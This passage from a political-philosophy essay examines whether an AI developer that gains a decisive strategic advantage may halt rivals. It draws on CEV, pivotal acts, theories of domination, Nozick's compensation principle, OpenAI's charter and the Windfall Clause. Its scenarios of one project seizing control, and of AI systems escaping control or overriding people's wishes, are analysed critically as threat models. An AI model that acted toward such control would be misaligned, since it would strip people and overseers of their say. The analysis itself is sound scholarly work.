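In the later version, the builders also keep a check for themselves. The AI would separately extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and use the result as a yes-or-no vote on the plan derived from everyone. After a "no", the AI would try again, leaving out whatever parts of people would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. After a second "no", it would shut down. There is a decent reason for this check, which is that most of humanity might turn out to want artificial people as slaves, and the builders should not have to help. The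 principle, in Arbital's words, is "Our own power may not be used against us". But that concedes much of Hanson's point, since the power belongs to the builders and everyone else shares it on terms the builders set.

The order of events also matters. Arbital describes CEV as much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It proposes that the first system carry out a limited task, a pivotal act, and that CEV is what everyone might agree in advance to do next. The builders would therefore stop their rivals while they alone controlled the AI, and the fair division would come later, if at all. Arbital does suggest setting up commitments and checks now to ensure that the division happens.

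Outsiders can insist on such commitments only if they know about the project. Hanson remarked in 2008 that if an AI took two years to become dominant and was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he said he would prefer more secrecy in AI research because it favours "localized concentrations of intelligence". Secrecy may be prudent for people who expect an attack, but it also prevents everyone else from objecting to the division before it happens.

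The better defence of developers who take control is that someone is going to take it anyway. Yudkowsky describes the programmers as people "stuck with a job that is frankly absurd". If superintelligence is coming whatever they do, a developer who shares control is far better than one who keeps it, and a developer who refuses the job leaves it to someone worse. That could excuse taking control. But the excuse depends on the emergency, not on sharing control equally afterwards, so it fails if the people affected could have decided together how to share it.

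### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that having power over people can wrong them even if they are treated well. He traces the idea to ancient Rome, where, he explained in an interview with Persuasion, a free person had to be free of a "boss". The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master leaves him alone, the slave does everything by the master's permission, which could be withdrawn tomorrow. Pettit concludes that freedom requires more than an absence of interference, because the master's power to interfere makes the slave unfree whether or not the master uses it.

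Pettit (2026) restates the argument in *Domination and Subordination* that a slave is unfree however much choice the master allows, because free people have legally secured independence across a standard range of choices, whatever others want them to do. On this view, freedom comes in degrees, and any domination reduces it somewhat.

Domination also affects how people behave. *Rawls and Non Domination* describes servility as its tell-tale sign. People who depend on another's goodwill have reason to flatter, and cannot look the powerful in the eye. A country that relied on one company's AI for its medicine and defence would have to be careful not to offend the company's chief executive, even one who had never threatened it.

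The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this idea to a single project that reaches AGI first and gains a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gave its wearer power over everybody else. Whatever its intentions, such a project would abruptly disempower every other country, organisation and individual. Many of them might be happy with the results, but they would be at the project's mercy, like a slave with a benevolent master. He thinks a large coalition of countries would be better than a company, but still somewhat illegitimate unless citizens supported it and preferably oversaw it, and their support would be hard to win during a fast transition. He says he is giving only one side of the case, and he allows that centralising AI may be the best option available.

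Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with legitimate ways to gain influence, such as sharing your values and hoping others adopt them, or selling people things they want and spending the money on what you care about. In both cases other people can say no, and they keep their own power while they decide.

The contrast holds up well for the methods but less well for their possible results. Lazar counts even sharing evidence with someone as exercising power over them, since it changes what they believe and want, and he worries about AI systems that shape the beliefs of whole populations. A company could also gain power over everyone by selling useful products until they all depended on it, even if each sale was legitimate. Pettit's objection applies equally to a master who paid an honest price for his slave and one who captured him. People who gain influence by trade therefore avoid the wrong of seizing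 control, but they may still wrong others by dominating them afterwards.

Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 criticism Pettit sets out to answer, doubts that freedom from domination should play such a large part in explaining what the state owes its citizens. Even if he is right, the objection to a single AI project can rest on equality instead. Lazar argues that when A has power over B but B has none over A, their relation is unequal "irrespective of whether A treats B well or poorly". To be equals, people need an equal opportunity to shape the rules they live under, even if many never use it.

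People living under CEV might still be dominated, even if the AI treated them well. Yudkowsky says that humanity would at no point hand its destiny to "an external god", because the AI would be acting on humanity's own wishes. However, the AI would be predicting those wishes. It would give some weight to a person's actual decision, but could override it if the person's wiser future self would predictably be horrified. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over as people grow wise enough for it. Until then, the AI would have the kind of power over them that a devoted guardian has over a child.

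He is wary of people who claim that sort of authority. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. He makes an exception for AI, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of meddling. But people would have to decide to switch the AI on, possibly over Fred's protests, and the exception doesn't obviously cover them. They could only answer that Fred would agree if he understood, and it is doubtful that imagined agreement can replace actual agreement.

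### How distrust leads to control

People who fear an AI holding concentrated power sometimes end up proposing to hold it themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears about AI, tries to explain this in the essay *When "yang" goes wrong*. He uses "yang" to mean active control and "yin" to mean letting things be. Someone who trusts neither nature nor competition to produce anything good will want a person with good values to take charge of both.

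Carlsmith's main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears that competition rewards whoever will sacrifice everything else for power. Alexander admits that central control risks producing a Stalin, but concludes that the only escape is "a Gardener over the entire universe". Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often accepts a similar risk. Yudkowsky's usual illustration of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He offers this as a rough guide to the power required, not as a literal proposal. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

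On this way of thinking, agents differ only in their values and their strength, so strength is good whenever the values are. But most people become suspicious when they hear that Bob is seeking power, and they stay suspicious when he explains that he means to do good. Carlsmith thinks they have learned something from the history of oppression and self-deception, and that checks and balances, individual rights and open societies exist partly because of that lesson. He also mentions the less flattering explanation that people dislike power when it isn't theirs.

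In a second essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies one of Yudkowsky's arguments to humans. Yudkowsky holds that an AI with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless, because small errors become enormous when something very powerful pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith points out that people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with a future of perfect experiences inside simulations, which Yudkowsky thinks would lose nearly everything that matters. If such small differences would make the future worthless, no person could safely rule everyone else, and you could not even trust yourself after reading a book that changed your mind.

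Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the future than a hostile AI would. But he argues that people have never needed identical values to live together, because nobody has been strong enough to impose theirs on everyone else. Making AI safe is therefore partly a problem about the balance of power. A plan that gives one group total control keeps AI from imposing its values on everyone, but lets that group do so instead.

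CEV is supposed to avoid this by drawing on everyone's values. That works best if people would come to agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still lacks a defence. If people would not come to agree, CEV should act only on the few things nearly everyone agrees on. An AI that only prevented disasters would be much easier to justify to people than one that rebuilt the world, though it would still need the power to overrule anyone whose actions threatened to cause a disaster.

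Carlsmith doesn't think having many AIs solves the problem either, since AIs that cared nothing for human beings might leave them out of any bargain. He argues that good people and institutions need enough hard power to protect themselves, but don't need to be dictators. A developer might accept that distinction and build defences against dangerous AI while leaving its rivals in business. People who favour pivotal acts generally think no such defence would hold. If they are right, the developer has to choose between stopping its rivals and leaving people unprotected from dangerous AI.

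### Unchecked power on both sides

Defenders of taking control can appeal to domination too. A developer whose AI might kill everyone is already deciding, without asking, whether billions of people will run that risk. When Lazar measures how much power one party has, he includes the risks to which it exposes others. Leaving rivals alone would therefore still leave people subject to domination. If ten companies can each risk human extinction, all ten dominate everyone else, and shutting some of them down might reduce domination overall.

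This is a good reason to end the rivals' power, but not a reason for one company to inherit it. Endangering people is also different from ruling them. A reckless laboratory may get everyone killed, but it cannot tell people how to live or make them flatter it, as a company that could stop any AI project on Earth might. Most people would rather be ruled than dead, so the danger of being killed may well be worse. But a company that removes that danger by putting itself in a position to rule still has to justify doing so, and if it continues to build advanced AI itself, people could face both dangers.

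A second reply is that power need not dominate anyone if other people control it. As *Rawls and Non Domination* explains, nobody can eliminate power, so modern republicans aim to eliminate arbitrary power, meaning power that is not properly constrained. A tax inspector can take your money, but only under a published law and subject to appeal. Lazar argues that people stay free when they collectively have power over those who individually have power over them. If a developer could close a rival's project only under a published law, for a fixed period and subject to someone else's veto, it would interfere with the rival by doing so but might not dominate it.

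Limits on power are reliable only if someone can enforce them. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator to deal with an emergency, normally for no more than six months. The custom lasted for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar, who had armies behind them, held the office without the old time limit. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could likewise ignore any limits on its power. It might keep a promise to step down, but everyone else would be relying on its good character, as the slave relies on the master's. Limits on a developer therefore have to take effect while others are still strong enough to enforce them.

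The veto also has to be independent. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future CEV was about to produce and answer only yes or no. This would give some protection against a mistake, but less against the programmers, because they would choose the judge.

Critics of Pettit's theory object that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then nobody has ever been free, because a large enough group of citizens could always combine against any one person. The sensible response is to treat domination as a matter of degree that depends on how hard the power would be to abuse. A chief executive who would need the help of thousands of employees, police officers and soldiers to abuse power dominates people much less than one whose AI could do all those jobs.

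Finally, good results can outweigh a real wrong, as Lazar allows. Yudkowsky often reasons this way. When he considers that CEV might turn out to be a tyranny of the majority, and that he might have thrown away humanity's one chance of complete liberty, he answers, "Better than being dead." If extinction really is the alternative and nothing milder would prevent it, his answer is hard to dispute.

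Even then, the actor would have to give the power back once the emergency was over, however well it had treated people. Cotton-Barratt would have more trust in people who decided to centralise AI if they had looked hard for alternatives and recognised something evil in what they were doing, because they would probably use the power more carefully.

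## May a dominant party buy out or forbid its rivals if it compensates them?

A developer that stops its rivals could at least pay them for what they lose. In chapters 4 and 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks when payment makes it permissible to stop someone by force. He describes a powerful organisation that forbids weaker parties to do something dangerous in order to keep other people safe, much like the plans discussed here. Nozick believes that nobody may override individual rights for the greater good, so he can't just argue that the safety of many outweighs the losses of a few.

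### The agency and the independents

Nozick imagines people living without a state. Each has rights to life, liberty and property, and may punish anyone who violates them. Most people hire a protection agency to do this for them, and one agency comes to dominate the region. A few independents refuse to join and keep judging and punishing offenders themselves. An independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves will sometimes punish an innocent client of the agency. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that private enforcement endangers everyone in the area, through open conflict or the fear of it.

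The agency may therefore stop independents from using unreliable methods on its clients. Anyone may resist an unreliable trial, and the clients have passed that right on to the agency, so it needs no special right of its own. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement against everybody else, so it has a monopoly in practice.

The ban leaves the independents unable to punish clients who wrong them, so the agency has to compensate the independents. The cheapest way is usually to protect them against its clients, at a discount for those who can't afford the normal fee. Nozick thinks such an agency is in effect a state, and that it arose without violating anyone's rights.

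He also considers letting people take risks and pay for any damage afterwards. Suppose a man tells you he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month in fear, and if he left you alone, you would get nothing for that fear. Money also cannot make up for some injuries, and some people could never afford to pay for the harm they caused. These objections are even stronger for AI, because if a developer's system killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate.

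### What the agency owes

Nozick's principle of compensation covers "actions that only might harm others". People who forbid such an action for their own security must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. The ban is a serious burden in a society that depends on cars, so those who gain safer roads owe him enough to get around by taxi, minus what he would have spent on a car.

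How much a person is due depends on what the other side gets by stopping him. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, distinguishes three cases by imagining that one party buys the other's agreement to stop:

- **Market compensation.** The buyer is better off because the seller is there to trade with, as a customer is better off for having a shop nearby. Someone who takes the goods without asking owes the price that bargaining would have produced. Nobody can know that price without actually bargaining, so there is a strong presumption against using force.
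- **Compensation for disadvantage only.** The buyer would be no worse off if the other person weren't there, but that person has reasons of his own for the activity. The epileptic and the independents are in this position.
- **Nothing.** The other person takes up the activity only to sell his agreement to stop. Handfield's example is a cynic who threatens to play Russian roulette on you unless you pay.

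Full compensation leaves someone exactly as well off as before. Market compensation is normally higher, because a seller usually gets more than the least he would accept. Compensation for disadvantage can be lower. Nozick describes a manufacturer who is forbidden to use his most profitable process because it is dangerous, but who has other profitable ones. He is worse off than he would have been, but he is at no disadvantage compared with other people, so he is due nothing.

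### A buy-out in numbers

Suppose a rival's AI project is worth $10 billion to it, and the best safe business it could run instead is worth $7 billion. Full compensation for stopping is then $3 billion. The leader would pay up to $13 billion for a halt, so if the two bargain freely, the price will be between $3 billion and $13 billion.

The halt is worth 10 more to the leader than it costs the rival. The payment determines who gets that surplus:

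| In $ billions | Leader pays | Rival ends with | Change for rival | Gain for leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at a price halfway between 3 and 13 | 8 | 15 | +5 | 5 |
| Forced halt with full compensation | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Forced halt with partial compensation | 1 | 8 | −2 | 12 |
| Forced halt with no compensation | 0 | 7 | −3 | 13 |

If the leader forces the rival to halt and pays it 3, the rival loses no money, but the leader takes the whole surplus. Handfield compares this to insisting on the hardest possible bargain every time. If the leader pays only 1, the rival bears 2 of the cost of making others safer, while the leader gains 12.

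In the manufacturer's case, Nozick might not require even the $3 billion in compensation, because a rival with a $7 billion business to fall back on is worse off but hardly at a disadvantage compared with other companies.

However, his lower rate applies only if the payer gains nothing except a smaller chance that someone will violate its rights. Suppose safety accounts for 4 of the leader's 13 and the other 9 is extra profit from having one fewer competitor. Nobody has a right to be free of competitors, so the leader should have to buy that advantage at a negotiated price or give it up. The leader could give it up by halting only the dangerous project and leaving the rival's customers, engineers and chips to other safe businesses. The halt would still be worth 4 to the leader, which is enough to cover the rival's loss of 3.

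### Merely risky, or already a wrong?

Several of Nozick's critics, including Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul, pose a dilemma. If an independent's risky method violates people's rights, the agency may stop it and owes nothing. If the method doesn't violate anyone's rights, the agency has no right to stop it, and paying compensation doesn't create one. Nozick replies that there is a third possibility, a right to forbid something only on condition of paying compensation.

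The best defence of that reply is that nobody knows in advance which risks will lead to harm. Imagine five AI projects that each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is nearly 10%, which is alarming, but all five would most likely prove harmless. If we stop them, their owners lose out because nobody can tell which project, if any, would cause a catastrophe. Compensation spreads that loss among the people who gain from the ban. It also tests whether the ban is worthwhile, because people won't pay for it if the added safety is worth less to them than the compensation they would owe.

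Nozick's principle fits AI developers less well than it fits the epileptic. He designed it mainly for important activities that almost everyone takes part in, such as driving. He says you owe no compensation to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and residents owe none to a factory owner they stop from using an unusual process that endangers them. Very few people build frontier AI, so developers look more like the factory owner. But Nozick admits that the answer depends on how one describes the activity. A developer's work can be described as creating a system that might escape control, which is rare, or as earning a living by writing software, which is common.

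Whether a laboratory is owed compensation for being shut down seems to be a matter of degree. A laboratory that knowingly ran a 10% risk of killing everyone would be playing Russian roulette with a ten-chamber gun, and its owners could not demand payment for stopping. A laboratory that accepts inspections, and whose danger is in real dispute, is much more like Nozick's epileptic driver and has a stronger claim. If the ban also covers the laboratory's harmless products, the case for compensating those losses is stronger still. Nozick would consider extending the principle to someone who has no other way to earn a living, so specialised engineers may have a better claim than investors who own shares in many companies.

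Nozick also discusses risks that are tolerable individually but not in total. Suppose the world could accept one AI project with a 2% risk but not five. In his view, no person or group, including the dominant agency, is entitled to choose which project may continue. The parties could agree to limit the risk, perhaps by drawing lots for a fixed number of permits that the winners could then sell. He expects such an agreement to break down, because each party would rather stay out of it and continue its own project while the others hold back.

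That discussion is closer to the AI race than the story of the tea leaves is, and it gives the leader much less support. Stopping a project that is far too dangerous by itself is different from stopping one because there are too many projects. In the second case, the leader's own project is part of the problem, and being ahead doesn't entitle it to be the one that continues.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) calls Nozick's account of when force may prevent risky acts "radically mistaken". He argues that the account's failure shows the limits of deriving the principles of a just state from a world without one. The problem of too many projects gives his argument some support, since somebody has to decide how much total risk is acceptable, and Nozick's isolated individuals have no way to do so.

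### Who pays, and who comes to collect

Nozick holds that the people who benefit from a ban should pay for it. If halting the rival made everyone on Earth safer, the $3 billion needed to compensate it fully would come to less than 40 cents per person.

Nozick, though, would not let the leader charge others for this compensation. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each resident one day a year to run it. He thinks that even if you have sometimes enjoyed the music, you don't have to give up a day, because people cannot give you benefits you didn't ask for and then demand payment. A leader that stops rivals on its own initiative is in the same position as those neighbours, so it would have to pay the whole amount itself unless the public had agreed to contribute, most plausibly through a government. That isn't very harsh, because the leader also gains power that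 nobody else gets. The argument leaves open what the leader owes outsiders for their loss of influence.

Generous payments could also attract new entrants. Suppose some founders can set up a frightening laboratory for $2 billion, with no prospect of a useful product, and expect an even chance that the leader will buy them out for $8 billion. They would expect to receive $4 billion on average, twice their costs. Nozick would deny them compensation because they only want to be bought out, but they are unlikely to admit that motive.

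Full compensation covers what a rival loses by stopping, not what the leader would pay to be rid of it. A sham laboratory loses nothing of value by stopping, so it is owed nothing, however frightening it looks. Nozick applies the same limit to secrets. A writer who leaves an embarrassing story out of a book may charge the person concerned for the lost royalties, but not for what that person would pay to avoid the shame. Full compensation is therefore safer than a bargained price because it doesn't reward sham laboratories, though it gives the leader all the surplus.

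Even investors in genuine projects have less reason to avoid dangerous ones if they expect full compensation for any halted project. The leader, or a government, could reduce this problem by compensating people only for money they invested before it announced the rule.

Bargaining can also fail when there are several rivals. Suppose there are two rivals like the one in the example, and a halt is worth 13 to the leader, but only if both stop. The rivals would lose a total of 6 by stopping, so a deal could leave all three parties better off. But if each holds out for 8, the total is 16 and the leader refuses. This gives a reason for compulsion with full compensation, but it doesn't show that the leader should be the one to use it.

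### Selling under threat

A rival might also sign a contract because it expects the leader to force it to halt otherwise. If the leader could do this without paying, the rival would be left with 7 instead of the 10 it has now, so it would accept a payment of 1 and end up with 8. The sale would look voluntary, but the rival would be 2 worse off than if the leader had left it alone.

Nozick argues that other people can narrow your options without making your choice involuntary, if they had a right to act as they did. For example, someone whose preferred partners have all married other people still marries voluntarily. By this standard, a company sells voluntarily if it sells because a competitor has won its customers with a better product, but not if it sells to avoid sabotage.

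Nozick's standard seems too lenient if a leader buys up scarce chips purely to force a rival to sell. Even if every purchase is within the leader's rights, the rival has no real choice. Competition law has its own tests for such tactics. A second difficulty is that the rival may have had no right to continue its project. If the project amounts to Russian roulette, a threat to stop it by lawful means takes away nothing the rival was entitled to, and the rival can't complain that the offer started from 7. Whether the sale is voluntary therefore depends partly on whether the project was already wrongful.

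### What money cannot replace

Nozick admits that he has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. Handfield regards this as a serious gap because the justification of the state depends on the idea. To fill it, he considers an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down wrongdoers. The agency's protection doesn't replace that thrill, yet Nozick would say she suffers no disadvantage. Handfield infers that disadvantage must be an objective measure, like a market price, that doesn't depend on how much a particular person cares.

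An objective measure of compensation is convenient because a founder could otherwise name any price for a lifelong dream. Handfield suggests that it may be fair when the benefits of a right are easy to replace. A court can make a debtor hand over $100,000 in banknotes, however attached to them she is. But it would be grossly unjust to make her work off the debt as a slave, because hardly anything could replace her freedom of movement. He concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer to someone who insists that the lost benefits are irreplaceable for her.

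When a rival is bought out or forbidden, its investors mostly lose money, which compensation can replace. But the developer and the people who trusted it to use its influence well also lose their say over how a powerful technology turns out, which is more like losing a freedom than losing money.

Nozick's agency compensates independents with protection from its clients, rather than just cash, because it has taken away their means of defending themselves against those clients. A rival that gives up advanced AI may likewise be exposed to whoever keeps it. Money alone would do little for a company or country that the leader could still ruin at will. The closest equivalent to the agency's protection would be an enforceable safeguard against the leader, such as guaranteed access to its systems on fair terms and a right to sue the leader in an independent court.

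Even that compensation may not satisfy a careful rival. The political theorist David Miller objects that an independent may reasonably believe his own methods are at least as good as the agency's, which would make the agency's services a poor substitute. A laboratory with a promising approach to safety could raise the same objection if the leader offered it a share in a project it considers less safe than its own.

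Forced halts are also open to objection even when the compensation is generous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick wavers between the view that others may not take what is yours without your consent and the weaker view that they may if they leave you no worse off. Chapter 4 leans on the weaker view, but Nozick himself says there that a system of crossing people's boundaries and then paying them uses people as means. Compensation can cover the loss without undoing that wrong. In the example, a rival forced to stop for 3 is no poorer, but it did not consent to stopping.

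### By what right does the strongest party judge?

In Nozick's story, everyone has the same right to stop dangerous methods, but only the dominant agency is able to use that right against everyone else. He doesn't think its power gives it any extra right. He concedes that the agency will tend to judge its own methods reliable and everyone else's unreliable.

He places some limits on what the agency may do. It may not punish people merely because it hasn't approved their methods in advance, but it may stop them if it has too little information to show that the methods are reliable. It would publish a list of the methods it accepts. When it delays an independent to investigate his method, it owes him full compensation for the delay if the method proves reliable, and otherwise only compensation for any disadvantage he suffers.

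These rules would suit AI well. A leader that wanted to halt a rival would first have to publish its safety standard and give the rival a chance to meet it. If the rival's project later proved safe, the leader would owe the full $3 billion, so it would have a reason not to raise false alarms.

But the same rules bind the leader. If everyone may demand evidence that a dangerous method is reliable, rivals may demand it of the leader's own project, and may try to stop the project if the evidence is poor. Since they are too weak to stop it, the leader alone escapes the test. A tea-leaf reader with the biggest army would escape it too, and in Nozick's story the strongest agency need not be the most reliable. An independent judge with power over both sides would correct this, but then the leader would no longer be the one deciding.

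Individualist anarchists, who share Nozick's belief in strong rights, object to the monopoly itself. The economist Murray Rothbard, their best-known advocate in the late twentieth century, argued that even a minimal state violates rights when it suppresses competing agencies. The anarchists expect agencies to agree on common rules and courts because customers want peaceful settlements and an agency that refused would lose business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Nozick treats such a network as a single dominant association, although its members might keep competing with one another.

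Developers could build a network of that sort by adopting common safety standards and submitting to the same inspectors. This would restrain them without putting one of them in charge. But an outsider with few customers could still cause a catastrophe, and losing business might not be enough to stop it. The network would then need some power to coerce, which its members could share.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

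In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. This promise avoids most of these problems because OpenAI would give way by choice, and would judge only when to give up its own project. OpenAI would also keep some room to bargain, because the charter left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which could include payment, jobs for its staff or a say in the joint project.

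The promise is weak in other ways. The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI alone would decide whether the other project was safe enough and shared the right values. Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. OpenAI was a young non-profit in 2018. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that by April 2026 it was worth about as much as Anthropic, then valued at $800 billion.

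It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The promise is not in the principles OpenAI adopted that month, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the promise intact. Earlier in June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that presents the new principles, not the charter, as the guide to its work. A competitor would be unwise to count on the promise.

The new principles contain a partial replacement. OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could slow several developers without removing any of them. It also fits the company's more recent view of competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration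 of power".

A stronger version of the 2018 promise would bind several developers at once. An outside body would decide when one project was close enough to success and safe enough for the others to join it, and the agreement would set in advance what the others would receive for stepping aside. The best time to sign would be while the leading companies are only a few months apart, because each would have to accept terms it could live with whether it finished first or had to stop.

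## What is owed to everyone else who bears the risk or loses influence?

A rival that has to stop can hire lawyers, bargain over compensation and point to the business it lost. Most people affected by a power-concentrating action can do none of this. Nozick's principle of compensation gives them no claim, because it protects only people who are banned from doing something. They may still have grounds to complain that the remaining developer exposes them to the risk that its own AI goes wrong, and that if the AI works, they lose influence to whoever controls it.

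### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the first complaint with a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from superintelligence although she neither agreed to it nor took part. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that other people's activities impose on them, whether or not harm follows.

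The law usually requires compensation only after harm occurs. A driver who speeds past you owes you nothing unless he hits you, which is tolerable if you survive to sue and he can pay. Bostrom and colleagues think their principle matters most when the victim would be dead or the person responsible could not pay, and an AI catastrophe could easily involve both.

Nobody could pay such compensation in advance. If we value a life at $1 million, compensating each person for a 1% risk of killing everyone would take $10,000. For 8 billion people, that is $80 trillion, about what the world produced in 2017. No developer has that much before its AI succeeds, so the only realistic payment is a share of the proceeds. This might be fair to the girl ex ante, judged by her prospects beforehand, but neither she nor anyone else would receive it if the catastrophe happened.

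Bostrom and colleagues warn that making people pay for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could discourage useful experiments. If a developer cuts the total risk from 10% to 4% by stopping reckless rivals, it may argue that outsiders owe it something. But if the remaining 4% comes from its own project, it is still imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. It could reasonably ask for some credit for the danger it removed, but it could not demand payment if Nozick is right that people need not pay for benefits they didn't request.

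### Concentration and permutation

The second complaint is about who ends up with wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which people's future positions have less to do with their present ones. Here is how each might change three countries' shares of world income:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
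|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Concentration only | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Permutation only | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Both | 2% | 8% | 90% |

Advanced AI could concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands or change who holds them (permutation). If it replaces human labour, more income will go to owners of capital, who are fewer and richer than wage earners. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or automated policing might let a regime rule without wider support. Rapid change could also ruin established businesses and reward lucky bets, which would mainly cause permutation. Bostrom and colleagues think extreme shifts are more likely with superintelligence than without it, though they do not predict any of these outcomes.

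Some forms of permutation preserve the advantage of the rich on average, such as an ordinary lottery in which people with more tickets expect to win more. If everyone instead drew a name from an urn and took over that person's position, the poor would expect to gain at the expense of the rich. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, not a few poor people swapping places with rich ones.

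An action that concentrates power may also cause permutation, a change in how actors rank in power. How much it causes depends on who acts. A single American project would leave the world's richest country on top, whereas a young company that overpowered its own government would overturn the existing order. Bostrom and colleagues recommend enough continuity to avoid unnecessarily large changes of either kind. A poor country might welcome protection against concentration but see little reason to preserve its low rank.

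### Insurance against losing the race

Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people are partly in this position with advanced AI, because nobody knows for certain when or where it will arrive, or who will build it. So people who might lose out have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share the benefits.

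Extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100 units, and each values wealth at the square root of its amount. The gamble is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1 to each country. An equal share of 10 units is worth √10, or about 3.2, so all ten should prefer to share.

Bostrom and colleagues think power works similarly. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even their own. This is a reason to guarantee people rights as well as income.

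The veil of ignorance about who will win the AI race is thinner now than in 2018. A few companies lead, and most countries know that none of their developers will win. The leading companies still have reason to insure one another against losing, but a country like Azerbaijan has little to offer them in exchange for a share of the benefits. Imagining that nobody knows who will win can still show what would be fair, but it gives the leaders no selfish reason to agree.

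### $40,000 for everyone

Sharing would be much easier if AI made the world extremely rich. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large world output would have to be for 5% of it to give everyone $40,000 a year. Paying the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would take about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries, so it would have to grow to about 50 to 75 times that level.

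That is about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take more than two centuries. Hanson has argued that doublings could come every year or even every month once computers can run copies of human minds.

At that level of wealth, whether the rich share at all matters more than how much they share. If 0.1% of a state's output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would matter far more than giving 10% instead of 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues call a guarantee of at least this much generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for very small quantities. It could come from many actors with different values, if each kept some influence, or from one extremely powerful actor, if that actor was at least slightly generous.

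The same paper, however, calls for some actor to be able to stabilise the world by force if catastrophe threatens, perhaps by establishing a singleton. That is hard to reconcile with continuity and a wide distribution of power.

Bostrom and colleagues offer a list of desirable features rather than a finished plan, so they have not necessarily contradicted themselves. They also want drastic measures only if the emergency arises. But an actor able to suppress a technology worldwide has that power before any emergency, and would probably decide when it had begun. The same actor might also owe everyone a share. The two aims are compatible only if people can hold such an actor to its promises.

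### Promising a share of future profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make such a promise before they have much to share. *FHI Report*, a summary of the proposal, describes the clause as a commitment to donate a significant amount of any "extremely large profits". In a 2019 talk, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe connects the clause to Bostrom's "common good principle" that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity.

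The company's obligation rises in brackets, much like income tax, but the brackets depend on its profit as a share of world output. Suppose it owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If the world produces $100 trillion a year and the company earns $2 trillion, it owes:

- nothing on the first $100 billion;
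- $9 billion on the next $900 billion;
- $200 billion on the last $1 trillion.

The total is $209 billion, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people. If world output grew to $5 quadrillion and the company earned a tenth of it, the company would owe about $90 trillion, or just over $11,000 per person. Signing costs little today because any one company is unlikely to become that rich.

The clause could benefit everyone, though that depends on who distributes the money. A contract would make it binding, but the company could exploit loopholes. It could spend its revenue on more chips and report little profit, or shift its profits to an affiliate that never signed. A rival that bought the company might refuse to honor the promise, so the clause would need to bind buyers and merged companies too. A company with superintelligence might not need profits, since its machines could make whatever its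 owners wanted.

Good drafting and determined courts could reduce all these problems, but neither would help against a company that no longer had to obey courts. The Windfall Clause is therefore most useful if a company becomes extremely rich but remains subject to the law.

### A charity that owns shares

Giving a charity part of the company avoids arguments about how to measure profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes an arrangement, adopted in October 2025, that gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26% of the company. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

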